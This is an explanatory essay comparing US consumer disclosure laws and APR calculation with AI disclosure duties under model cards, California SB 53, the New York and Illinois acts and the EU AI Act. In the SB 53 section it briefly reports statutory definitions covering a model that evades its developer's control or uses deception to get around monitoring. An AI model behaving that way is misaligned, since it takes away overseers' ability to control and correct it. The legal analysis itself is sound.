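# Mandatory Disclosure for AI Systems and the Consumer's Right to Be Informed

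## The right to be informed and the documents AI developers publish

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to buyers, the public or a regulator. Americans see these disclosures on new car window stickers, in loan paperwork and on cigarette packs. Congress created many of these duties between 1960 and 1980, and some US states have recently begun to impose similar ones on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models. The older laws rest on an idea that President John F. Kennedy called "the right to be informed" in a message to Congress on 15 March 1962.

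In *Special Message to the Congress on Protecting the Consumer Interest*, Kennedy (1962) listed four consumer rights: to safety, to be informed, to choose and to be heard in government. He defined the right to be informed as including both a ban on deception and a duty to inform. Buyers are to be protected from "fraudulent, deceitful, or grossly misleading" information, advertising, labels and practices, and "to be given the facts" they need for an informed choice.

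A seller can usually comply with a ban on deception by keeping quiet. A car dealer who never mentions the interest rate on a loan has not lied, but the buyer signs without knowing what the loan costs. Only a duty to inform would require the dealer to disclose the rate. By 1962 federal law already included much of the ban on deception. Kennedy traced it back to an 1872 statute against mail fraud, reported that mail-fraud convictions had risen 35 percent in a year, and listed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) actions over false advertising of refrigerators, house paint, sewing machines and other goods. He had to ask Congress for new legislation to create a duty to inform.

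Kennedy's definition of the right does not include the words "complete" or "truthful," though later summaries often say a seller's information must be both. The difference matters because a buyer may need much less information to choose than the seller has. Kennedy did call for "full disclosure" from lenders and for promotional material for drugs that gave the bad effects along with the good, but he made those demands for particular products and left them out of the general right.

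### Different remedies for different products

The same message proposed quite different remedies for loans and for drugs. Consumer debt, including mortgages, had almost tripled in a decade to well over $200 billion. A Senate subcommittee under Paul Douglas had heard evidence of borrowers paying far higher rates and fees than they believed. In one study Kennedy cited, used-car buyers paid interest averaging 25 percent a year, and very few knew it. He asked for a law that would make lenders disclose the actual amounts and rates in advance but would not control what they charged. He compared it to the "Truth-in-Securities" laws of 1933-34, which require companies to publish facts about the shares they sell and let investors decide whether the shares are worth buying.

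Disclosure alone was not enough for drugs. More than 9,000 new drugs had come to market in 25 years, and no law required a maker to prove beforehand that a drug worked. Over 20 percent of the drugs listed in one professional handbook since 1956 failed, when tested, to live up to at least one of their sponsors' claims. Farm animals had more protection, since a 1913 act already banned the sale of worthless serums for hogs, sheep and cattle. Kennedy asked Congress to require proof of effectiveness, as well as safety, before sale, and to let the government withdraw its approval if serious doubt arose later. His successor, Johnson (1964), reported in *Special Message to the Congress on Consumer Interests* that new drugs now needed approval for effectiveness.

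Kennedy wanted disclosure for drugs as well as approval. He wanted advertisements aimed at physicians to disclose ingredients, efficacy and adverse effects, and he wanted each drug to have a simple common name so that buyers could compare prices. Five out of six television sets in American homes could receive only 12 of the 82 channels, and labels would not have created an audience for the other 70. He asked Congress to let the communications regulator dictate what new sets must be able to receive.

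Kennedy gave no rule for choosing among these remedies, but the cases suggest one. Disclosure suits a fact that the seller already knows and that buyers will weigh differently. A lender knows the rate on a loan, so the law need only make the lender reveal it in a form the borrower can use, and borrowers may reasonably differ about whether the rate is worth paying. Approval before sale suits a fact that someone must first establish, about a failing few buyers would accept. Nobody may know whether a drug works until somebody runs a proper trial, patients can seldom tell from taking it, and hardly anyone wants a drug that fails.

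### Why sellers know more than buyers, and why they may keep quiet

Economists call the underlying condition information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a bargain knows things that affect its value and the other does not. Much of it arises because the seller made the product or wrote the contract, has seen the test results and complaints, and sells the product every day, while the buyer may buy it only once. Kennedy added that the gap was widening. A typical supermarket stocked about 1,500 food items before the Second World War and over 6,000 by 1962, and 90 percent of prescriptions were for drugs unknown twenty years earlier. Nixon (1969), in *Special Message to the Congress on Consumer Protection*, similarly argued that as products became more complex, more could go wrong with them and lay buyers could readily understand less about them.

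A package can mislead shoppers even when its price and weight are accurate. Suppose a shopper compares a 13½-ounce box at 47 cents with a "large economy size" of 15¾ ounces at 56 cents. The small box costs about 3.48 cents an ounce and the large one about 3.56, so the economy size is the worse buy. The maker of the large box has no reason to point this out, and few people will do the division in the aisle.

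In theory, competition should lead lenders to disclose their rates voluntarily. The lender with the lowest rate has every reason to advertise it. Once it does, the lender with the next-lowest rate has a reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst lender stays silent and everyone can guess why. But this argument assumes that buyers notice missing information and can check what sellers claim, and that every seller calculates the figure in the same way. Without a common figure, honest disclosure can put a lender at a disadvantage. In 1962, a lender that quoted the true yearly cost would have looked more expensive than a rival that quoted a lower-sounding number for the same loan.

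This is why a disclosure law can help honest sellers as well as buyers. Kennedy held that manufacturers who label packages properly have a right to expect the same of their competitors, and Nixon said government consumer programs help conscientious businesses against careless or dishonest ones.

### The statutes that followed

Johnson wanted "Let the seller make full disclosure" to replace the old doctrine of "Let the buyer beware." Congress passed more modest laws, each requiring disclosure of a few specific facts in a set place or at a set time.

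The U.S. *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required every pack to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." It also barred anyone from requiring any other health statement on the pack or, until July 1969, any health statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. Its declared policy was to inform the public and to protect commerce from differing and confusing rules. A disclosure law can thus limit what a seller must reveal as well as set a minimum.

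The following year, the U.S. Congress's *Fair Packaging and Labeling Act* (1966) required labels on packaged goods to state the net quantity in a uniform location on the main panel, in legible type of a regulated size, without qualifying words that might exaggerate the amount. Truth in Lending followed as Title I of the U.S. Congress's *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968). It centers on the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan as a single percentage, calculated by a method set in law. Its stated purpose was to let borrowers "compare more readily" the credit terms on offer, and that wording remains in the U.S. Congress's *Consumer Credit Protection Act* as amended to September 2025.

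Two 1975 laws required disclosures about what happens after a purchase. The U.S. Congress's *Magnuson-Moss Warranty—Federal Trade Commission Improvement Act* (1975) requires a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product to state the warranty's terms in plain language. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act put mileage on the window stickers of new cars, where it has appeared since the mid-1970s, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *History of Fuel Economy Labeling*. The U.S. Code (2017) now specifies what the label must contain.

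| Statute | What the seller must disclose | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, 1965 | A health warning in fixed words | Anyone who buys or handles the pack | On the pack at sale and afterwards |
| Fair Packaging and Labeling Act, 1966 | What the product is, who made, packed or distributed it, and the net quantity | Shoppers | On the label while the product is on display |
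| Truth in Lending Act, 1968 | Amount financed, finance charge, APR and payment schedule | The individual borrower | Before the lender extends credit; for revolving accounts, before opening and again with each bill |
| Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, 1975 | The terms of any written warranty | Buyers and prospective buyers | Before the sale |
| Energy Policy and Conservation Act, 1975 (now in the U.S. Code) | Fuel economy, estimated yearly fuel cost, and the range for comparable cars | New-car shoppers | On the car while it is for sale |

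Several of these laws were written to avoid regulating the product itself. The lending law left state limits on interest rates unchanged. The packaging law let regulators define terms like "large" and "giant," but that power did not let them limit the sizes makers could sell. The warranty law expressly bars the FTC from requiring a company to offer a warranty. This approach extends Kennedy's loan remedy to other goods by having the government decide what buyers should know and leaving them to decide what to do with the information.

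Except for the cigarette warning, which is the same sentence on every pack, each required fact is also a quantity or written term that someone other than the seller can verify. An inspector can weigh the box, and a borrower's lawyer can recompute the finance charge.

### Model cards, system cards and capability evaluations

A business that builds a customer-service tool on an AI model is in much the same position as Kennedy's shopper. The developer (the organisation that trained the model) chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the failures. The deployer (the organisation that uses the model in a product or service) sees mainly what the developer has published, and the deployer's customers often see less.

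The documents developers publish go by several names. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the main types. A model card describes an AI model's intended uses, limits and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, introduced the format and proposed a list of sections, with details to consider in each. The card should give basic information about the model and describe the data used for training and testing. It should name the uses the developer intends and the unintended uses it can foresee, which NTIA calls "on-label" and "off-label" uses, terms borrowed from medicine. It should also report performance on relevant measures and show how that performance varies with the group of people affected or the setting of use.

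A system card covers more than a model card. Engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued for the format in 2022 with an example from their own products. A model that identifies what is in a picture may be used in one system that flags harmful content and another that recommends posts, and a card for the model alone reveals little about either. Their system card was meant to explain, step by step, how the whole system handles an input. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told NTIA that a model's effects also depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Developers now use "system card" mostly for the long document that accompanies a model's release and covers safety testing and safeguards.

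Much of the content of such a document comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping with a cyberattack. These evaluations measure how much the model can do when testers push it, so the score depends partly on how hard they push. The score is useful to a regulator worried about misuse, but it may not show a buyer how often the model will get an invoice wrong in ordinary use.

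NTIA found that developers citing the same 2019 paper filled in its outline very differently. Meta's card for LLaMA gave the share of training data from each source, including 67 percent from one web collection and 4.5 percent from the code site GitHub. For the successor, Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data, excluding data from its own products. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its training method or the computing power used to train it. BigScience, a research project, published a model card for BLOOMZ, a separate data card and a paper on the method. Google's card for PaLM 2 covered intended uses and known limitations, but when NTIA wrote, Google had published no comparable document for Bard, the chat service the public used, which ran on PaLM 2.

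These documents date from 2023, several generations of models ago. NTIA acknowledged that some of the differences might have good technical reasons. But it complained that readers could not tell whether a missing detail reflected a decision by executives or a fact about the system, and that nobody outside the company could compare one card with another.

Here again, the two parts of Kennedy's definition lead to different results. OpenAI wrote openly that it would give no further details about GPT-4, so only a duty to inform, not a ban on deception, could have made it disclose them. It is less clear that consumers needed those details. A model's size and the source of its training text matter to researchers, rivals and the people whose writing went into it, but they do little to help someone decide whether to trust its answers about a tax return. The case of Bard comes closer to what Kennedy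 had in mind, since users of a consumer product had no document about it.

Some of this publishing is now mandatory. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, which the US state laws define as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model card or system card can serve as that report.

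Disclosure for AI models resembles disclosure for both loans and drugs. The developer already knows some of the facts, as a lender knows the interest rate. Others, such as how often the model errs or whether it can help build a weapon, can be learned only through testing, as with a drug. Testing an AI model is unusually difficult because it can give two different answers to the same question a minute apart, and its developer can change it after release without the customer noticing.

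The statutes of the 1960s and 1970s assigned a duty to a particular seller, chose a measure and a test for it, allowed some error, and provided for updates, checking and a reader who could use the result. Which of those parts still work when the product behaves as an AI system does?

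## What AI disclosure laws require and whom they inform

Truth in Lending requires lenders to give borrowers a few figures, while AI disclosure laws divide the information among four audiences: people who use an AI product, businesses that build on or run an AI system, the general public, and government offices. California's law has applied since January 2026, and so have some of the European Union's duties. Other EU duties began in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU duty that most resembles a product label begins in December 2027.

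### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers," which have trained a frontier model or started to. The 10^26 threshold counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have several duties beyond those that apply to every frontier developer, according to the bill's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

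Before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report must contain seven facts:

1. the developer's website
2. a way for a person to communicate with the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images
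6. its intended uses
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four further matters:

1. its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
2. the results of those assessments
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
4. the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework for that model

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person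 did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a water company wants a model to answer customers' questions about their bills. From the seven facts, the company would learn whether the model handles Spanish and whether the developer's terms forbid a use it has in mind, but not how often the model gets a bill wrong. The four summaries would not help with that either, because misstating one bill in twenty would annoy customers and could lead to a lawsuit, but it falls far short of a catastrophe under the definition. If the developer's revenue is below $500 million, the company gets the seven facts but no test results.

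The safety framework, a separate document, describes how a large developer manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its security for model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds).

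Each developer sets its own thresholds, so if two developers each report that a model stayed below their threshold for help with biological weapons, a reader cannot conclude that the two models are equally safe. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting." The statute mandates a standard list of headings, but it prescribes no test, unit or layout for what goes under them.

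Two other kinds of report go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first covers models that a company uses internally. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report on it. Large developers must therefore send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

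The second kind concerns "critical safety incidents." Three of the four types involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth type covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. Frontier developers of any size must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

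The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will release anonymized and aggregated information about incidents in an annual report to the legislature and governor.

A reader may also have trouble telling whether the law covers a given model, because the seven facts don't include the amount of computing used in training, and some developers keep it secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with a preference for definitions that outsiders can verify.

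### New York and Illinois

An amendment has made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act a close copy of California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the earlier text with the same seven facts and four summaries as California's, and nearly the same framework. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

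| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Model covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Geographic scope | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None stated for transparency reports |
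| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing on company ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| First annual state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

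Older accounts of the New York law can mislead because the law was amended. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law sets a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe by harm to 100 people. The amended text contains neither figure, and its numbers match California's.

In New York and Illinois, large developers must have an ownership document, called a "disclosure statement," on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It lists the developer's business names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and has little to do with informing buyers. Each state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

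New York's new office may adopt rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The California and Illinois acts contain no comparable clause, so New York looks the most likely of the three states to prescribe a common format for the transparency report without new legislation.

None of the three laws extends its duties to companies further down the chain of sale. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. California and Illinois define the term in much the same way. A software firm could therefore sell dental clinics a scheduling tool built on a frontier model, and these statutes would not require it to tell the clinics which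 model it used. The 1966 packaging law, by contrast, requires the weight to be printed on the box that the shopper picks up.

#### Which Illinois duties begin in 2027

Law firms describe the Illinois start dates differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives a 2028 start only for the audits. Levi and colleagues say the safety framework also starts in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) begins a sentence with the 2028 date and then lists the framework, transparency reports, incident reports and ownership filing, so a reader could easily conclude that all of these requirements start in 2028. The firm's list of key points shows only the framework and the audits as delayed.

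The act's last section brings it into force on 1 January 2027, and each duty begins that day unless its own clause gives a later date. Only section 10(a), on the framework, and section 10(d), on the yearly independent audit, start later, on 1 January 2028. A company that only later grows into a large developer gets extra time to arrange its first audit. The clauses on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports give no date of their own, and the clause on the ownership filing names 1 January 2027, so all four duties begin that day.

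From 2027 a large developer must summarize risk assessments made under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. A developer might argue that it has nothing to summarize in the meantime. That argument looks weak for any company that California already covers, because California requires it to publish a framework, and the Illinois definition is broad enough to include that document. The gap will probably make no practical difference for most of the companies concerned.

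Illinois also requires developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims." A researcher could then gather every developer's summaries automatically. But the act does not specify common fields, so the summaries may well be paragraphs of prose that each developer organizes differently.

### The European Union's three sets of duties

The EU's AI Act is much broader than the state laws, and its disclosure duties appear in three separate places. It applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a finished system in its work. Americans would usually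 call a firm that builds a product on another company's model a deployer, but in EU law it is a "downstream provider."

In July 2026 the EU amended the act and postponed some of its duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The dates below come from the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and from the Council of the EU's adopted text of the amendments (2026).

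| Duty | Who must disclose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Notices that a chatbot or content is AI (Article 50) | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 (Article 50(2)) | System providers | 2 December 2026 |
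| Instructions for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit (Article 13) | System providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law (Article 13) | System providers | 2 August 2028 |

#### Instructions for high-risk systems

High-risk systems are those whose use could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples including credit scoring, exam scoring, software that sorts job applicants' CVs, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

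Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to supply instructions for use that the deployer can understand. The instructions must identify the provider and explain the system's intended purpose. They must also give the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system, including the metrics, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. Where appropriate, they must describe how the system performs for the particular groups of people on whom the deployer means to use it. Other items cover input data, human oversight, maintenance and the system's logs.

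This would give a bank choosing credit-scoring software a figure for how well the software works and a warning about when it works worse, which is roughly the information the water company could not get from SB 53. Providers of most systems in the listed uses must also register them in an EU database and include the instructions, and most of that database will be open to the public. The bank could therefore read several vendors' instructions before signing with one.

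The bank will have to wait for these instructions, however, and may never receive them for a product it already owns. A high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that bought its software in 2026 is therefore not entitled to Article 13 instructions unless the vendor makes such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

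#### Documentation of general-purpose models

Article 53 covers the models underneath the products, such as the large language models that power chatbots. It sends different documents to different readers.

The most detailed document is for regulators. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires it to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method, the training data and how the provider obtained them, the computing power used, and known or estimated energy consumption. The provider keeps this file and must give it to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement unit for AI) or a national authority on request. If a model poses "systemic risk," which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the file must also describe the provider's evaluations in detail, with their results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the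 model misbehave.

Downstream providers get a shorter document. Under Annex XII, it must cover the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of building the model into a product, and information about the training data. Annex XII does not list evaluation results. Article 53 imposes a general duty to give downstream firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A demanding customer might read that as covering test scores, but a provider could as easily satisfy it with a page of prose. Firms that intend to integrate a model are entitled to this information, as are firms that have already integrated one, so a firm can use it while still choosing a model.

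The public receives less information than regulators and downstream firms. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template, and California's AB 2013 requires something similar from developers of generative systems. Providers of open-source models need not prepare the documents for regulators and downstream firms unless their models pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

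The EU has partly standardized this documentation. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form that combines the items from both annexes. The form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories that use the form all report the same items, mostly as descriptions, but the public has no right to see the completed forms.

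California and the EU thus give different audiences access to evaluation results. A large developer in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but SB 53 does not require it to give the state a fuller version for a deployed model. In the EU, the AI Office can demand detailed results, but Article 53 does not require developers to tell the public anything about them. A company that operates in both places may post a short account of its tests on its website and keep a longer one on file for the AI Office.

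#### Notices that something is AI

Article 50 deals with a much simpler fact: whether a person is dealing with AI at all. It has four main parts.

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect its origin.
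- Deployers of systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing them, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The July amendments delayed only the requirement for machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market, which have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Chatbot and deepfake notices got no delay, as the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS explains in its *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

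The amendments also allow for a common format. The Commission is to encourage codes of practice on marking and labelling AI content, and may impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Similarly, for high-risk systems, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications for a group of requirements that includes Article 13 if standards bodies do not supply adequate technical standards.

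China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require labels that people can see or hear, and hidden labels in a file's metadata for software to read.

### Readers and what they can compare

The table groups the disclosure duties by who receives the information. "Compare" means that a buyer could choose between two products based on what the law requires sellers to disclose.

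| Reader | What the law gives them | Could a buyer compare products with it? |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Notice that a chatbot or a piece of content is AI (EU, China) | Only AI against non-AI |
| Deployer: firm building on a model | Annex XII documentation (EU) | Yes, on formats, input size and licence; not reliably on performance |
| Deployer: organisation using a high-risk system | Article 13 instructions with accuracy levels (EU, from December 2027) | Yes, though vendors may use different tests |
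| Public | Seven facts, four summaries and safety framework (US states); training-data summary (EU) | On languages, outputs and permitted uses; hardly at all on safety |
| Regulator | Annex XI file (EU); internal-use summaries and incident reports (US states) | No, because buyers never see it |

End users, whom Kennedy had most in mind, get the least information. An AI notice can help someone who would rather speak to a person or who wants to know whether a video is real. But like the 1965 cigarette warning, it is much the same on every product, so it cannot help anyone choose between two chatbots. End users may also read the transparency reports that developers publish in California, but those reports contain little about the ways most people use chatbots.

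AI affects some people who are not buying anything, such as job applicants whose CVs go through sorting software. When the high-risk rules begin, EU employers that use such software to help decide on applicants will have to tell them so. Applicants did not choose the software and cannot switch to another, but they can perhaps use this information, for example to question the decision.

The public documents do contain some material that a careful buyer could use. Buyers can rule out models by language and output type, so a company that needs Polish can skip a model that doesn't list it. Of the four summaries, the one on outside evaluators is probably the easiest to compare, because a buyer could reasonably prefer a model that independent testers have examined to one that only its developer has. But the developer describes the "extent" of outside involvement in its own words, so a week's access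 through the public interface could look much like a month inside the company.

Most of what the state laws require serves a purpose that the California legislature described as alerting policymakers and the public to "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems. People who never buy a model may want to know whether it helps with making a nerve agent, and they need someone competent to read the assessment more than they need a way to rank the model against its rivals. Confidential reports to an emergency agency suit this purpose, and so does a definition of catastrophe that excludes errors such as wrong water bills. Neither does much for the part of Kennedy's right that concerns choosing between products, although both the California and New York legislatures listed protecting consumers among their reasons for acting.

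These laws can inform buyers indirectly about safety practices, because anyone can read a document posted on a public website, and journalists, insurers and corporate purchasing departments can pass on what matters. DLA Piper observes that state disclosure rules have national effects for the same reason, and that three large states now have nearly the same law. But these intermediaries cannot pass on figures about the errors an ordinary customer is likely to meet, because the laws do not require developers to publish them.

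Article 13 comes closest to requiring such figures. However, two vendors of CV-sorting software could each declare 94 percent accuracy after measuring different things. One might measure how often its software agrees with human recruiters on engineering jobs, and the other might measure the share of its recommended candidates who are still employed a year later. Both would meet the article's requirement to state an accuracy level and a metric, but an employer still could not tell which product is better.

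## The annual percentage rate and the lack of a common measure for AI

An employer choosing between two products that are each "94 percent accurate" is in much the same position as an American borrower before 1968. A bank might quote 6 percent, a furniture store 8 percent and a small-loan company 2½ percent a month. Each calculated its rate differently, so the borrower could not tell which loan was cheapest. Requiring lenders to disclose a rate would have changed little, because they already had one to quote. Truth in Lending therefore started by defining the rate, specifying which charges count as the cost of credit and giving one formula for converting that cost into a yearly percentage.

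### One loan, four rates

Suppose a borrower takes out a $1,000 loan and repays it in 12 monthly payments of $90, for a total of $1,080. The credit costs $80. Before the Act, lenders could describe that cost in at least three ways, each of which had supporters (Fleming, 2018, *The Long History of "Truth in Lending"*).

| Method | Who favored it | Rate on this loan | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
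| Discount | Banks | 7.4% | $80 as a share of the $1,080 repaid |
| Add-on | Stores selling on credit | 8% | $80 as a share of the $1,000 borrowed |
| Monthly | State-licensed small-loan companies | 1.2% a month | Charge on the balance still owing each month |
| APR | All lenders, since July 1969 | 14.45% | Exact monthly rate times 12 |

The discount and add-on rates come out low because they treat the borrower as having the whole sum for the whole year. But the borrower repays part of it every month and so owes about $554 on average, and $80 is 14.45 percent of that.

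The Act calls the $80 the finance charge. This is the sum of all charges the lender imposes as part of giving credit, including interest, loan fees, the cost of a credit check and the extra that a store charges for paying over time. The definition mattered as much as the formula because lenders had long moved part of their price into fees. One lender remarked in the 1910s that 2 percent a month plus a fee of a dollar or two "sounds better" than 3½ percent, though it might bring in more. If the lender in the example also withheld a $20 fee from the $1,000, it could still quote 8 percent add-on, but the APR would rise to about 18.3 percent.

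The statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1606*, defines the APR as the yearly rate that produces the finance charge when the lender applies it to the unpaid balances. The CFPB's *Appendix J to Part 1026*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out the arithmetic. At the end of each period the balance goes up by the charge earned in that period and down by the payment. If *B* is the balance, *P* the payment and *i* the rate per period, then after payment number *k*:

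*B*ₖ = *B*ₖ₋₁(1 + *i*) − *P*ₖ

The last payment must bring the balance to zero. Working backwards from there gives the formula for the amount financed, *A*:

*A* = *P*₁/(1 + *i*) + *P*₂/(1 + *i*)² + … + *P*ₙ/(1 + *i*)ⁿ

Each term on the right is the present value of one payment, which is what that payment is worth on the day of the loan. The APR is *i* times the number of periods in a year. The equation for a loan like this one cannot be rearranged to isolate *i*, so one finds it by trial and error. At 1 percent a month the twelve payments of $90 are worth $1,012.96, which is too much, and at 1.5 percent they are worth $981.68, which is too little. At 1.2043 percent they are worth $1,000, so the APR is 12 times 1.2043, or 14.45 percent. In the first month, $12.04 of the borrower's $90 pays for credit and $77.96 reduces the debt.

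Multiplying the monthly rate by 12 is a convention. Compounding it over a year would give 15.45 percent, which an economist could defend as more accurate. But for a borrower comparing two loans, it matters far more that both lenders use the same convention.

The current regulation, in the eCFR's *Determination of annual percentage rate*, allows lenders to disclose an APR within one eighth of a percentage point of the exact rate, or within a quarter of a point if payments are irregular. The lender in the example may print 14.5 percent but not 14 percent. On this loan, an eighth of a point amounts to about 70 cents.

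Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, who introduced the first bill in 1960, wanted a much looser standard. "We do not expect great accuracy," he wrote to a banker. He was content with whole numbers because he mainly wanted borrowers to know that a loan cost 12 percent when the lender said 6. By 1967 he had left the Senate, his ally William Proxmire had taken over the bill, and its stated purpose had become competition among lenders. Shoppers choosing between loans at 14.2 and 14.6 percent need a more precise figure than borrowers who only need a warning. According to Fleming, the 1968 Act set the margin of error at a quarter of a point for most loans. In 1979 the Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending; Calculation and Disclosure of Annual Percentage Rates* replaced the existing rounding rule with the margin of an eighth of a point.

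### Sixty years of argument over the rate

Lenders and reformers had been fighting over how to state the price of a loan since the 1910s. At the time, most states capped interest at 6 or 7 percent a year, too little to cover the cost of making very small loans. In 1916 a group of small lenders formed a trade association and began drafting a model state law with the Russell Sage Foundation, a charity that studied living conditions. The lenders wanted to quote a discount rate plus fees, but the foundation won its demand for a single monthly rate, fees included, on the unpaid balance.

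The resulting Uniform Small Loan Law gave borrowers something close to today's APR in monthly form. This figure did little to help them compare lenders, since almost every licensed lender charged the legal maximum of 3.5 percent a month. One lender's attorney later said its purpose had been "to shock the borrower."

Other lenders would not adopt it. Morris Plan banks, which lent to people who could find a co-signer, might offer $100 at "6% discount plus fees." The borrower received $92, after $6 in interest and a $2 fee, and paid $100 in monthly installments over the year. By the modern formula, that is a rate of about 15.7 percent. The banks kept the quoted rate at 6 percent by treating the monthly payments as purchases of stock certificates, so on paper the borrower owed the full $100 until the end of the year. A Sage official put the real rate on Morris Plan loans at over 19 percent. The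 bankers answered that the loan and the stock were separate transactions, and that the fee was an expense, not interest.

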